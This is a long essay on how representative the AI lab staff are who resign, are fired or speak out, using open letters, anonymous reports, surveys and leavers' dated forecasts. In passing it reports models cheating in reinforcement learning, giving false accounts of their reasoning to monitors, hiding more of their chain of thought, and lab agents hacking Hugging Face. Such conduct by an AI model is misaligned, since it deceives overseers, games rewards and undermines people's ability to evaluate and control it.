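Hubinger and Marks are also the employees one would expect to speak first, because both lead safety teams and discussing what could go wrong is close to their job at Anthropic. It is hard to tell from their replies whether an engineer on the pretraining team or a salesperson could have posted the same thing. They also don't represent all current lab staff, some of whom mocked Coxon's claims.

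Hubinger and Marks did not endorse everything in Coxon's post, which contained a risk estimate and the accusation that "Neither company is acting responsibly." Hubinger endorsed the estimate but defended his employer, which he believed was "trying its best". Marks came closer to the accusation when he wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure, but he was describing AI developers in general. The replies are good evidence that senior safety staff could publish an alarming estimate without resigning, but they don't show that staff could call their own lab irresponsible. Coxon's accusation was also narrower than it sounded. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared what the pressure to race would lead to.

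Coxon doesn't seem to have been suppressing his views for three years, either. Will DePue, a former colleague, described him to Hindustan Times as a "normal researcher" with typical concerns. A friend once urged him to leave pretraining because it might be dangerous for the world, but he stayed, assuming that governments would coordinate a slowdown if they ever needed one. At first he intended only to leave Anthropic, and he later concluded that resigning could itself be useful. He kept quiet for most of his time at the labs largely because he was less worried then. His testimony about other people is stronger evidence of silencing than his own case. He rejects the label "whistleblower" because, he says, he only said in public what researchers discuss privately.

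The whole sequence also has a rival explanation. In a pure cascade, people change what they say publicly but not what they think. An event that alarmed everyone at once would change both, and outsiders would see the same run of announcements. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July. Andrew Curran, a commentator on AI, wrote that attitudes among the people he knew at the labs had begun to shift in June, as they watched more persistent and capable models in internal tests. His remark, which appears in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, is based on his own acquaintances. If it holds more widely, private views had already changed by the time Coxon posted, and some of what looks like people breaking their silence was people changing their minds.

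### "Pacing the Frontier"

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, many of his colleagues signed a public warning. On 28 July 2026, staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller labs published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

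SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories to the statement on the first day. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported more than 1,200 by the next afternoon. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In November, Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean muy peligrosos* (2026) gave the total as 1,386. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

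*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, collects comments that some signatories added. Leo Gao wrote that the world is "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Micah Carroll wrote that people might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Both worked at OpenAI when they wrote this, and little in Coxon's thread about the danger itself goes much further.

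The wording may explain why so many people signed. The signatories asked every lab to show restraint at once, so nobody had to weaken their own employer relative to a competitor. If people stay silent largely because they believe a rival would do worse, a joint request should make them more willing to sign. Unfortunately for this explanation, the same design also weakens other reasons for silence. An employee whose chief executive has signed runs no career risk by signing, and might even feel pressure to do so.

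A letter that management would rather not see is a better test of whether staff will speak out. Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen restrictions on the use of AI. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits on military AI*, both companies were reportedly negotiating for the kind of arrangement that Anthropic had refused. Staff can evidently oppose a deal their own managers want, at least when many sign together and a competitor's employees join them.

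Most staff signed nothing. On the evening of the launch Andrew Trask divided the number of signatories at each company by its headcount on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

LinkedIn headcounts are rough, and they include lawyers, recruiters and sales staff whom the organisers may never have approached. thezvi thinks the effort went mainly into senior people, of whom far more than 4 per cent signed. Company approval can't fully explain the differences, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, yet OpenAI's signing rate was a third of Anthropic's. Anthropic may attract more worried people, or worry may be more respectable there. Google's low figure could mean its staff feel less free to speak, or that fewer of them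 are alarmed.

The number of signatories grew by 252, about 22 per cent, between the first day and November, although the Hugging Face investigation, Coxon's resignation and the chief executives' own warnings all fell in those months. That is slower growth than a cascade would produce. Perhaps the organisers had already reached nearly everyone willing to sign, since names for such letters are usually collected before publication.

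The joint statement is mild and never mentions extinction. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, accused the drafters of "softpedaling". thezvi agreed that they had been vague, but thought this was deliberate, so that people with different levels of alarm could all sign. A joint statement has to be acceptable to its least worried signatory, so its mildness doesn't show that the others were afraid to say more, and Gao and Carroll did say more on the same day.

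### What staff told Axios anonymously

On 24 November 2026, Axios cited more than two dozen anonymous sources in reporting that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI believed the companies' unreleased models were too powerful to release safely. Some sources thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and feared the executives would put profit before safety.

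We can roughly gauge what anonymity adds by comparing these claims with what current staff had already published under their own names. The sources' technical worries were hardly new. They said that models had learned to cheat in reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for passing tests, and that some models gave false accounts of their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, had written openly in September that models were becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" (Wright, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders Over AI Safety*). Extinction had also been discussed publicly for months.

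Staff who spoke anonymously added criticism of executives, details about unreleased systems, and a demand to stop training now. Confidentiality agreements explain why the details about unreleased systems came anonymously. Loyalty, influence and career risk would discourage criticism of executives, which Hubinger and Marks had also left out of their replies to Coxon. This pattern is the best evidence so far that staff hold back accusations more than risk estimates.

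The evidence also comes from only two dozen sources, while Anthropic and OpenAI together had about 16,000 staff on LinkedIn. Reporters look for people with something to say, and contented employees seldom contact them. The report therefore shows that such views exist inside the labs, but not how common they are.

The sources may not all have been current staff. Wright describes them as "familiar with the debates" inside the labs, which could include advisers or people who had recently left. Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to 'Trick Us'* (2026) calls them all employees. A group that mixes current and former staff can't serve as the anonymous benchmark for judging whether former staff are unusual.

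The companies disputed the criticism but did not deny that staff were worried. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company could slow down or hold back a model even when that was costly, and an OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements might delay releases. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said the public deserved to hear from the employees directly. But Anthropic's shares had started trading the week before, so an employee who told Congress under their own name that unreleased models were out of control could also reduce the value of their colleagues' savings.

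The complaint about executives seems to conflict with Marks's remark that concern rises with seniority. Both can be true if the sources and Marks meant different things. An executive may be more frightened than a junior engineer and still press ahead, because they also believe a rival would do worse. To junior staff, that would look like indifference.

### What surveys can show about fear of speaking

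A survey could show how common these experiences are, but researchers have barely begun to survey lab staff on this question. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that works for stronger employee protections, is running a survey with Coventry University. The survey is open to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. The questions cover what concerns staff could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how their companies evaluate concerns, and which channels they could use.

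AIWI has promised a report, but its description of the survey gives neither results nor a sample size, so it can't yet show how many staff are afraid to speak. AIWI recruits respondents through what it calls verified entry points, which give a first indication that they work where they claim to, rather than drawing a random sample from a staff list. It also asks about trivia that only insiders would know and removes answers that contradict each other. These checks should keep out pranksters, but they don't make the respondents typical of staff, which will limit what any results can show. People with a grievance have more reason than others to take a fifteen-minute whistleblowing survey, while the most frightened may not open it.

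To reassure frightened staff, AIWI lets respondents skip any question, including the one about where they work. On the survey page, it promises to collect no metadata, such as records of when and how someone answered. Further down the same page, however, AIWI says it screens out fake responses partly by monitoring metadata on how people complete the survey. There may be an innocent explanation, but a nervous security engineer would notice the discrepancy. AIWI has also said that it won't compare companies, which rules out using the survey to test whether Google's staff feel less free to speak than Anthropic's.

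The AIWI survey questions are about raising concerns, which mostly means accusations and disclosures. An employee could feel unable to report a skipped safety test but comfortable telling a podcast that AGI will arrive in 2029. Even a large, representative version of the survey would therefore provide little evidence about whether staff slant their forecasts.

A list experiment, which pollsters sometimes use when they expect people to hide their views, could measure staff silence more directly. Respondents are split at random into two groups. One sees three harmless statements, and the other sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "My lab's leaders are being reckless." Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, so no single answer reveals whether someone agrees with the sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 1.4 statements on average and the second with 1.7,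 about 30 per cent of staff hold the sensitive view. A third group would be asked about it outright, with names attached, and the difference between that 30 per cent and the share who admit to the view would be the silencing effect for that statement.

The method needs a lot of people. If answers typically vary by about 0.9 around the average, two groups of 200 would give a margin of error of roughly 18 percentage points, so the true figure behind the 30 per cent estimate could be anywhere from 12 to 48 per cent. Getting 400 lab employees to answer would be hard, and nobody is publicly known to have tried it.

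## Who resigns, who is fired and who is heard

Staff who can't change their lab or say what they think of it can resign. In the earlier arithmetic, $b$ is how far their views differ from those of colleagues who stay. Social scientists were studying such differences long before AI labs existed.

### Why leavers are rarely typical

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people in a declining organisation can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them try voice for longer before they exit. He noticed that the members who care most about quality often leave first, so the organisation loses the people who would have pushed hardest for improvement. One of his examples was parents who move their children from a declining state school to a private one. The equivalent at a lab is the researcher who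 cares most about safety testing and leaves first when managers rush it.

Hirschman also described situations in which people stay longer as things get worse, and these may fit AI better. Parents who change schools escape the bad school, but a researcher who leaves OpenAI because its models might kill everyone is no safer afterwards. Members of such an organisation may stay because they fear that things will deteriorate faster without them, and if they do leave, they do so to fight from outside. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a similar reason for staying. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, he puts the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more and has said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. A high risk estimate by itself is therefore a poor predictor of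 resignation. The people most likely to leave are those who are worried and no longer believe they can do any good from inside.

Staff objections can also be more effective when a lab fears that people will leave. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that such objections have worked surprisingly well, partly because labs fear that employees will come to see them as "the bad guys" and become harder to hire and keep. If so, a lab's most sought-after researchers can get the most by objecting, and have less need to resign.

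The psychologist Benjamin Schneider described a slower process in *The People Make the Place* (1987). People apply to organisations that suit them, the organisations hire applicants who seem to fit, and those who turn out not to fit leave. Schneider called this attraction-selection-attrition and expected it to make an organisation's members more alike over time. On his account, a lab could lose both the engineer who thinks its safety reviews are too weak and the one who thinks they waste time.

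Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* describes Anthropic as a firm started by an earlier wave of departing OpenAI safety staff. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its alignment work, joined Anthropic in August 2024. These moves may partly explain why Anthropic's staff signed "Pacing the Frontier" at three times the rate of OpenAI's. They also complicate comparisons between former and current OpenAI staff, because views that were unusual at OpenAI may be ordinary at Anthropic.

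Chance alone would also make the first leavers look extreme. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They imagine a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish. Most of them think publication is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, after which everyone knows. When any member of a group can act alone, the outcome depends on whoever is keenest to act, and that person is often the one who has made the largest error. If each of $N$ people has a probability $p$ of misjudging the situation badly enough to act, the chance that at least one of them does is

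$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If $p$ is 1 per cent, this is about 10 per cent for a group of ten and 95 per cent for a group of 300.

Resigning commits nobody else, so it isn't strictly a case of the unilateralist's curse, as leaking a model's design would be. But the same statistics apply. Suppose the evidence at a lab justifies an estimate of a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and people read that evidence with enough random error that about two-thirds of them estimate between 4 and 23 per cent.

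The most alarmed of 100 staff would then typically give an estimate of a bit under 60 per cent, and the most alarmed of 1,000 a bit over 70. If the more alarmed half of the 100 left, their typical estimate would be only about 20 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for those who stayed. A single leaver's estimate should therefore be discounted much more than the average of a large group of leavers.

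Bostrom and his co-authors advise people in this position to treat their colleagues' restraint as evidence. A researcher who is the only one of 100 to find the lab intolerable should ask what the other 99 have noticed. That is sensible if the others are holding back because they judge the lab acceptable, but friendships, equity and career worries also hold them back. The advice also assumes that everyone has seen the same evidence. If only some people have read the incident logs, the most alarmed person may be the best informed.

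### OpenAI's safety staff in 2024

Kokotajlo's count of OpenAI's AGI safety staff, which fell from about 30 to about 16 by August 2024, is the closest thing to a measurement of exit selection at a lab. For comparison with ordinary turnover, SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles, estimated in 2025 that about 67 per cent of OpenAI's hires were still there after two years, compared with about 80 per cent at Anthropic. Spread evenly, OpenAI's rate would mean losing roughly 12 per cent of staff in eight months, or about four people out of 30, whereas the safety group lost about 14 by Kokotajlo's count.

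That gap is too large to attribute to chance, though the count is one critic's estimate and it is unclear who counts as "AGI safety staff". OpenAI also disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people, in May 2024. Teams that lose their leaders and their assigned work tend to lose members, regardless of anyone's views on extinction risk.

Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that he couldn't speak for everyone who had left, but suspected they shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and unready for it. Jan Leike, who had co-led Superalignment, lent this some support when he said on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But Leike's complaint was about priorities, and Schulman left for a rival that was also trying to build AGI. Lilian Weng, another OpenAI safety leader, went to Thinking Machines,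 a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer. People who thought building advanced AI was intolerable would probably not have taken those jobs.

Kokotajlo's departure follows Hirschman's sequence closely. He was already considering leaving before November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and then had to take him back. Three board members who focused on AGI safety lost their seats, which Kokotajlo said "sealed the deal". He stayed for about five more months and later regretted not leaving sooner. He also described safety researchers as increasingly marginalised and said that communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what they could publish. Speaking up was getting harder for the whole group, which would help explain why so many left without coordinating.

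A count of resignations also misses people who leave safety work but stay at the company. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry from head of its Preparedness team, which tracks catastrophic risks, to work on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the role the following spring to become an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI announced neither change when it happened. Candela said he wanted to get back to building things, and nothing suggests he was protesting.

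### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher, in April 2024. The Information reported at the time that the company accused him of leaking. That June, he said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies stealing its secrets, and had shared it with some board members after a serious security incident. He said human resources then gave him a warning.

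He said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about preparing for AGI that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing anything sensitive. When he asked what in it was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also said the company told him the security memo was a major reason it fired him instead of warning him again.

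OpenAI told the New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his separation, and it disputed his description of its security. He says he sent a document outside the company, but the two sides disagree about whether it was confidential and whether sharing it was the real reason for his departure. If OpenAI objected to the planning date, it may have had a basis for doing so, since a company's own timeline can be confidential.

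### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) quotes the company's statement that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

The dispute began with a leak about how OpenAI's models reason. Many current models write out their working in a chain of thought, which people can read for signs of misbehaviour. On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but showed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. The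 staff found that some of the researchers had set messages on the app Signal to disappear. A week later OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

Balesni said the investigators suspected that the leak had come through Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Greenblatt had been helping METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and he denies giving confidential information to reporters. The researchers' accounts of what OpenAI told them differ from one another:

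| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR through unsanctioned channels | He was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, so talking to it was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which implied a leak | He had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from what he shared |
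| Wang | She opened an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked it to remove that access |

Wang said she opened one sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman then told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves its objection to Wang's conduct unexplained. The spokeswoman also said OpenAI had not approved Signal, but that using it was not the sole reason for the dismissals. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he received nothing in writing.

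On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied being the source of the leak and said the article had damaged their efforts to get labs to agree limits on models that people can't monitor. OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). In the statement, which ETV Bharat carried in *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI's research leaders alleged a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" but did not describe it. They also wrote that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

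The stated reason is therefore mishandling sensitive information, and the public can't check it. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* points out that a company that had retaliated against its critics would have strong incentives not to admit it. People who lost their jobs for carelessness would also prefer to think they had been punished for their principles. Secrecy about model designs is not an obvious pretext, though. When Anthropic agreed to give METR staff access much like an employee's, it told its own staff not to share model architectures with them.

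*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, collects the three researchers' earlier public posts. Balesni had written that AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and that he was very happy to be allowed to say so. Hubinger gave about the same figure as Balesni and kept his job at Anthropic. Leo Gao and Daniel Selsam had made comparably stark statements while at OpenAI and were not among the three fired, so if OpenAI was punishing alarming estimates, it was doing so very selectively.

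Korbak and Balesni stood out more for how much they dealt with outsiders. Rules about outside contact affect safety staff most, because their work often requires it. A lab that enforced such rules regardless of anyone's opinions would still tend to dismiss worried people more often than others.

The dismissals probably also made the remaining staff more cautious. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. In Hirschman's terms, voice had become riskier, so some people who would have spoken up will leave or keep quiet instead. Either response would widen the gap between what former and current staff say in public.

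### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at about the same time. He had led the writing of its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, and he explained his decision in an essay for The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, describes him as "not even that worried about existential risk", so he doesn't fit the idea that the people who leave are the most frightened.

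Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’* reports that Robinson describes a threat to humanity's survival as an extreme possibility. He compares AI with nuclear power and argues that an irreversible loss of control would do far more harm than any single meltdown, in a passage quoted by Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. But he doesn't appear to have offered a probability or a date. His main complaint is that OpenAI fixes problems after they appear, and he wants it to learn from industries that plan for failure, such as aviation.

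Robinson's background is also unusual among safety staff who have left. He trained as a lawyer, co-founded an organisation called Upturn and worked as a consultant to the White House science office before joining OpenAI in 2023, according to Mint's *Who is David Robinson?*. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, which discusses his interview with Ezra Klein, reports that he arrived sceptical of both the enthusiasts and the doomsayers, but decided after three years at OpenAI that he couldn't dismiss the arguments about catastrophe.

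So Robinson became more worried while he worked at OpenAI, before there was any question of his leaving. He may have learned from the evidence he was summarising. The writer at Talking Points Memo suggests, less flatteringly, that anyone who works somewhere for three years absorbs many of its assumptions. Kokotajlo had similarly said that the majority's opinion shapes what counts as reasonable at OpenAI. If labs change their staff in this way, a leaver's alarm can be typical of the lab but unusual among people outside it.

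A month before the news of his departure, Robinson voiced his doubts in a post saying that OpenAI was changing significantly by the day, but that he didn't know whether it was changing fast enough. He considered staying to fight for a different approach but concluded that the pace of work made this nearly impossible. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, OpenAI replied that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

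His case suggests that people's opinions of their lab's conduct may predict resignation better than their estimates of extinction risk. Turner's departure from DeepMind over a military contract also suggests this. If that is right, selection will make leavers' accusations unrepresentative of their colleagues' opinions, but their forecasts may be closer to the average than people assume.

### The publicity filter

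Staff numbers give a rough idea of how strong the publicity filter is. LinkedIn listed about 10,500 OpenAI staff in July 2026. At SignalFire's estimated attrition rate, a company of that size would lose roughly 1,900 people a year. Probably a few dozen of them at most, or one or two in every hundred, criticise OpenAI publicly and by name. The proportion was similar in 2024. Five former employees put their names to "A Right to Warn", while the AI Whistleblower Initiative repeats a forum estimate that OpenAI's exit terms had bound more than 500.

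The filter can operate even when exit selection doesn't. Let $a$ be the share of leavers who are alarmed, $p_a$ the chance that the public hears from an alarmed leaver, and $p_c$ the chance that it hears from a calm one. The share of alarmed people among those the public hears is

$$\frac{a\,p_a}{a\,p_a + (1-a)\,p_c}$$

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 leavers are alarmed, the same proportion as among the staff who stay. If the public hears from 5 per cent of the alarmed and 0.5 per cent of the calm, it hears from ten alarmed people and four calm ones. Alarmed people are then 71 per cent of the voices but 20 per cent of the leavers. The earlier subtraction would count that whole difference as $b$, because it doesn't separate the effect of a lab driving out alarmed people from the effect of the press interviewing them more often.

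How much people say after being fired can depend on the individual. The Information reported that OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 over the same alleged leaking. Aschenbrenner gave a long interview and became one of the best-known forecasters of AGI, while Izmailov has said little publicly about the episode. Mint's list of senior people who left OpenAI in 2026 includes the chief revenue, operating and marketing officers, none of whom has become known for warnings about AI.

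Palisade Research, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published video interviews on frominside.ai with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, out of 22 it had recorded. According to Smartmania's summary of the site's FAQ, Palisade acknowledges that the sample isn't representative: it approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to accept, and members of safety teams are over-represented. The only interviewee from Anthropic is Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade.

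In the series, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, compares the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Nanda's figure of at least 10 per cent is closer to the middle of the field than Irving's, which a viewer might take as the insiders' view. When AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024, the median estimate was again 10 per cent, and the mean was 18. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, though, so the 1,489 respondents also selected themselves. Mary Phuong, who works at DeepMind, warns of bias in the other direction, telling viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

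The series includes people who still work at labs, whereas the New York Magazine cover feature that thezvi mentions interviewed prominent people who had quit in protest. Such an article can show what protesters think, but it would exclude people who left for a better salary or a shorter commute.

*Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Employer Reviews* (2018), by Ioana Marinescu, Nadav Klein, Andrew Chamberlain and Morgan Smart, measures this kind of filter in employer reviews. Glassdoor asks some visitors to write a review in exchange for fuller access to the site. Reviews that people wrote unprompted were more often extreme. Since nobody knows what all employees think, the researchers also ran an experiment in which they randomly required some online workers to review their employer and let others choose. The voluntary reviews again had a different distribution from the required ones, and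 a large enough payment reduced the difference.

Volunteers on Glassdoor leave too many one-star reviews and too many five-star ones, so the average can be roughly right even when moderate people are missing. The public record on AI labs is probably more lopsided, because people who loved working at a lab mostly still work there, and grateful farewell posts rarely make the news. As the experiment suggests, researchers could correct for this by drawing names at random from LinkedIn profiles that list a lab as a past employer and paying everyone who answers the same short questionnaire. Some would refuse because of confidentiality agreements, but the researchers would at least know how many.

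## What the same people said before and after leaving

Comparing what people said before and after leaving avoids the problem that those who leave and speak up are rarely typical. If Kokotajlo was always more alarmed than his colleagues at OpenAI, that difference cancels out. This leaves $s + c - r$ from the earlier arithmetic, where $s$ is silencing, $c$ is any change that leaving caused, and $r$ is whatever still holds him back.

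People who published a forecast while working at a lab didn't need to leave to publish it. If someone publishes a forecast only after leaving, either the lab had kept them quiet or they changed their mind, and what they said before joining can help to tell which. If they voiced the view before joining, stopped while employed and repeated it after leaving, that suggests the lab kept them quiet. A view that first appears a year after leaving is more likely to be new.

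Few leavers have made enough dated statements to compare their views before and after leaving. Kokotajlo and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who both left OpenAI in April 2024, have made enough. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's leaders on readiness for AGI until October 2024, has made some. With David Robinson's statements, we can compare only his criticism.

| Person and subject | Before leaving | After leaving | Change at exit |
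|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, timeline | Median 2029 (August 2021), 2027 (December 2022 to February 2024) | 2027 (January 2025), 2028 (April 2025), end of 2030 (January 2026) | None |
| Kokotajlo, risk | No dated series | 70% (June 2024) | Unknown |
| Kokotajlo, criticism | No comparable public accusation known | "Recklessly racing" (June 2024) | Large |
| Aschenbrenner, timeline | Very uncertain (March 2023), planning for 2027–28 (late 2023, internal) | 2027 "strikingly plausible" (June 2024), 2027–28 (November 2026) | Little |
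| Aschenbrenner, risk | About 5% over 20 years (March 2023) | Failure could "easily be catastrophic" (June 2024) | Unclear |
| Aschenbrenner, criticism | Mild in public (March 2023), sharp in an internal memo (2023) | Sharp in public (June 2024) | Large in public |
| Brundage, timeline | Huge economic effects in "years (not decades)" (October 2024) | Bet on AI's abilities by the end of 2027 (December 2024) | Little |
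| Brundage, risk | No percentage in his exit essay | No comparable figure | Unknown |
| Brundage, criticism | No lab is ready for AGI (October 2024) | OpenAI is rewriting its own history (March 2025) | Moderate |
| Robinson, criticism | Unsure OpenAI was changing fast enough (a month before news of his exit) | OpenAI's culture is broken (autumn 2026) | Large |

### Kokotajlo's date was already public

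Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that has published his past forecasts. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives his median date for AGI, the date by which he thought it had an even chance of arriving, at fifteen points since 2018. The group defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at nearly every cognitive task, though some of the older entries refer to slightly different milestones.

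His forecast changed most before he joined OpenAI. In 2018 he gave a 30 per cent chance by 2040, which the group reads as a median of roughly 2070. By November 2020 he saw about a 50 per cent chance that the "point of no return" would come by 2030. His median was 2029 when he published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021. He wrote that scenario one year at a time, from 2022 to 2026, treating each imagined year as fact before writing the next. Scott Alexander, who later worked with him on AI 2027, thinks the scenario held up remarkably well. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* he lists only a few misses, such as US limits on chip exports to China, which the scenario placed in mid-2024 but which came in late 2022.

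Kokotajlo's median fell to 2027 during 2022. The group's history dates his arrival at OpenAI to late 2022 but also quotes him as saying he joined early that year, so it is unclear how long he had worked there when his view changed. GPT-4 had reportedly finished pretraining before the public knew about it, and he may have seen evidence that outsiders lacked.

The median then stayed at 2027 until January 2025, nine months after he resigned. In February 2024, while still at OpenAI, he wrote that he would need his money within three years because "that's about when we get to 50% chance of AGI". He therefore had not needed to leave OpenAI to state the date he gave the New York Times that June.

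Working at OpenAI does seem to have kept Kokotajlo from publishing the story behind his date. He had meant to continue his 2021 scenario to 2027 and beyond, until it reached "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc." Alexander explains that Kokotajlo couldn't speculate freely in public while he worked at OpenAI, and the sequel didn't appear in those years. AI 2027 came out in April 2025, although work on a first draft had begun in January 2024, before he left. Its own summary, reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum by a user named Manuel, lists "experience at OpenAI" among the things that informed the scenario. Leaving allowed Kokotajlo to publish much more of his reasoning, but his date had been public all along.

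Since leaving, Kokotajlo has moved his median forecast later, to 2028 in February 2025, the end of 2029 that August and December 2030 in January 2026, though the group has since brought its forecasts forward somewhat. Several newspapers exaggerated the delay. They compared the year AI 2027 had treated as most likely with the date from the group's new model, which by default used a colleague's settings and not Kokotajlo's. The Washington Post also compared that year with Kokotajlo's own new median. The most likely year and the median can be far apart in a single forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 10 in 2029, 5 in 2030 and 50 per cent later or never. The most likely year is 2027 but the median is the end of 2030, so a reporter who compared the two would wrongly conclude that the forecast had moved back three years.

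The group's history doesn't cover risk, so it can't show whether the 70 per cent risk estimate Kokotajlo gave in June 2024 was also a view from before he left.

### Aschenbrenner changed his mind before he left

Aschenbrenner was already known in AI safety circles before OpenAI hired him (Fortune, 2025), and his views from that time are public. On 29 March, in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Aschenbrenner (2023) complained that far too few people were working on how to control AI more capable than humans. He counted about seven at OpenAI, out of some 400 staff. But he blamed a shortage of good researchers and thought OpenAI "would love to hire more".

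In a footnote to that post on his blog, For Our Posterity, he said he was much less certain about AGI timelines than most people in the field. He expected AI progress to lead to about 90 per cent automation, as past technologies had, and thought only full automation would transform the world. He put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad within 20 years at about 5 per cent.

Later that year he joined OpenAI's Superalignment team. A few months after the team's launch, he wrote the document with the line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028, which OpenAI cited when it dismissed him. The line may not have been his own median forecast, since OpenAI had publicly given the team a four-year planning horizon. But in Patel's *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a June 2024 podcast interview, he described 2023 as when AGI stopped being "this theoretical, abstract thing" for him. In *Situational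 Awareness*, the essay series he released the same day, Aschenbrenner (2024) called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

The internal document suggests that most of his shift towards short timelines happened in 2023, while he was at OpenAI or about to join. Without it, a reader comparing the blog post with the essays would see a sharp turn and might attribute it to his dismissal two months before the essays.

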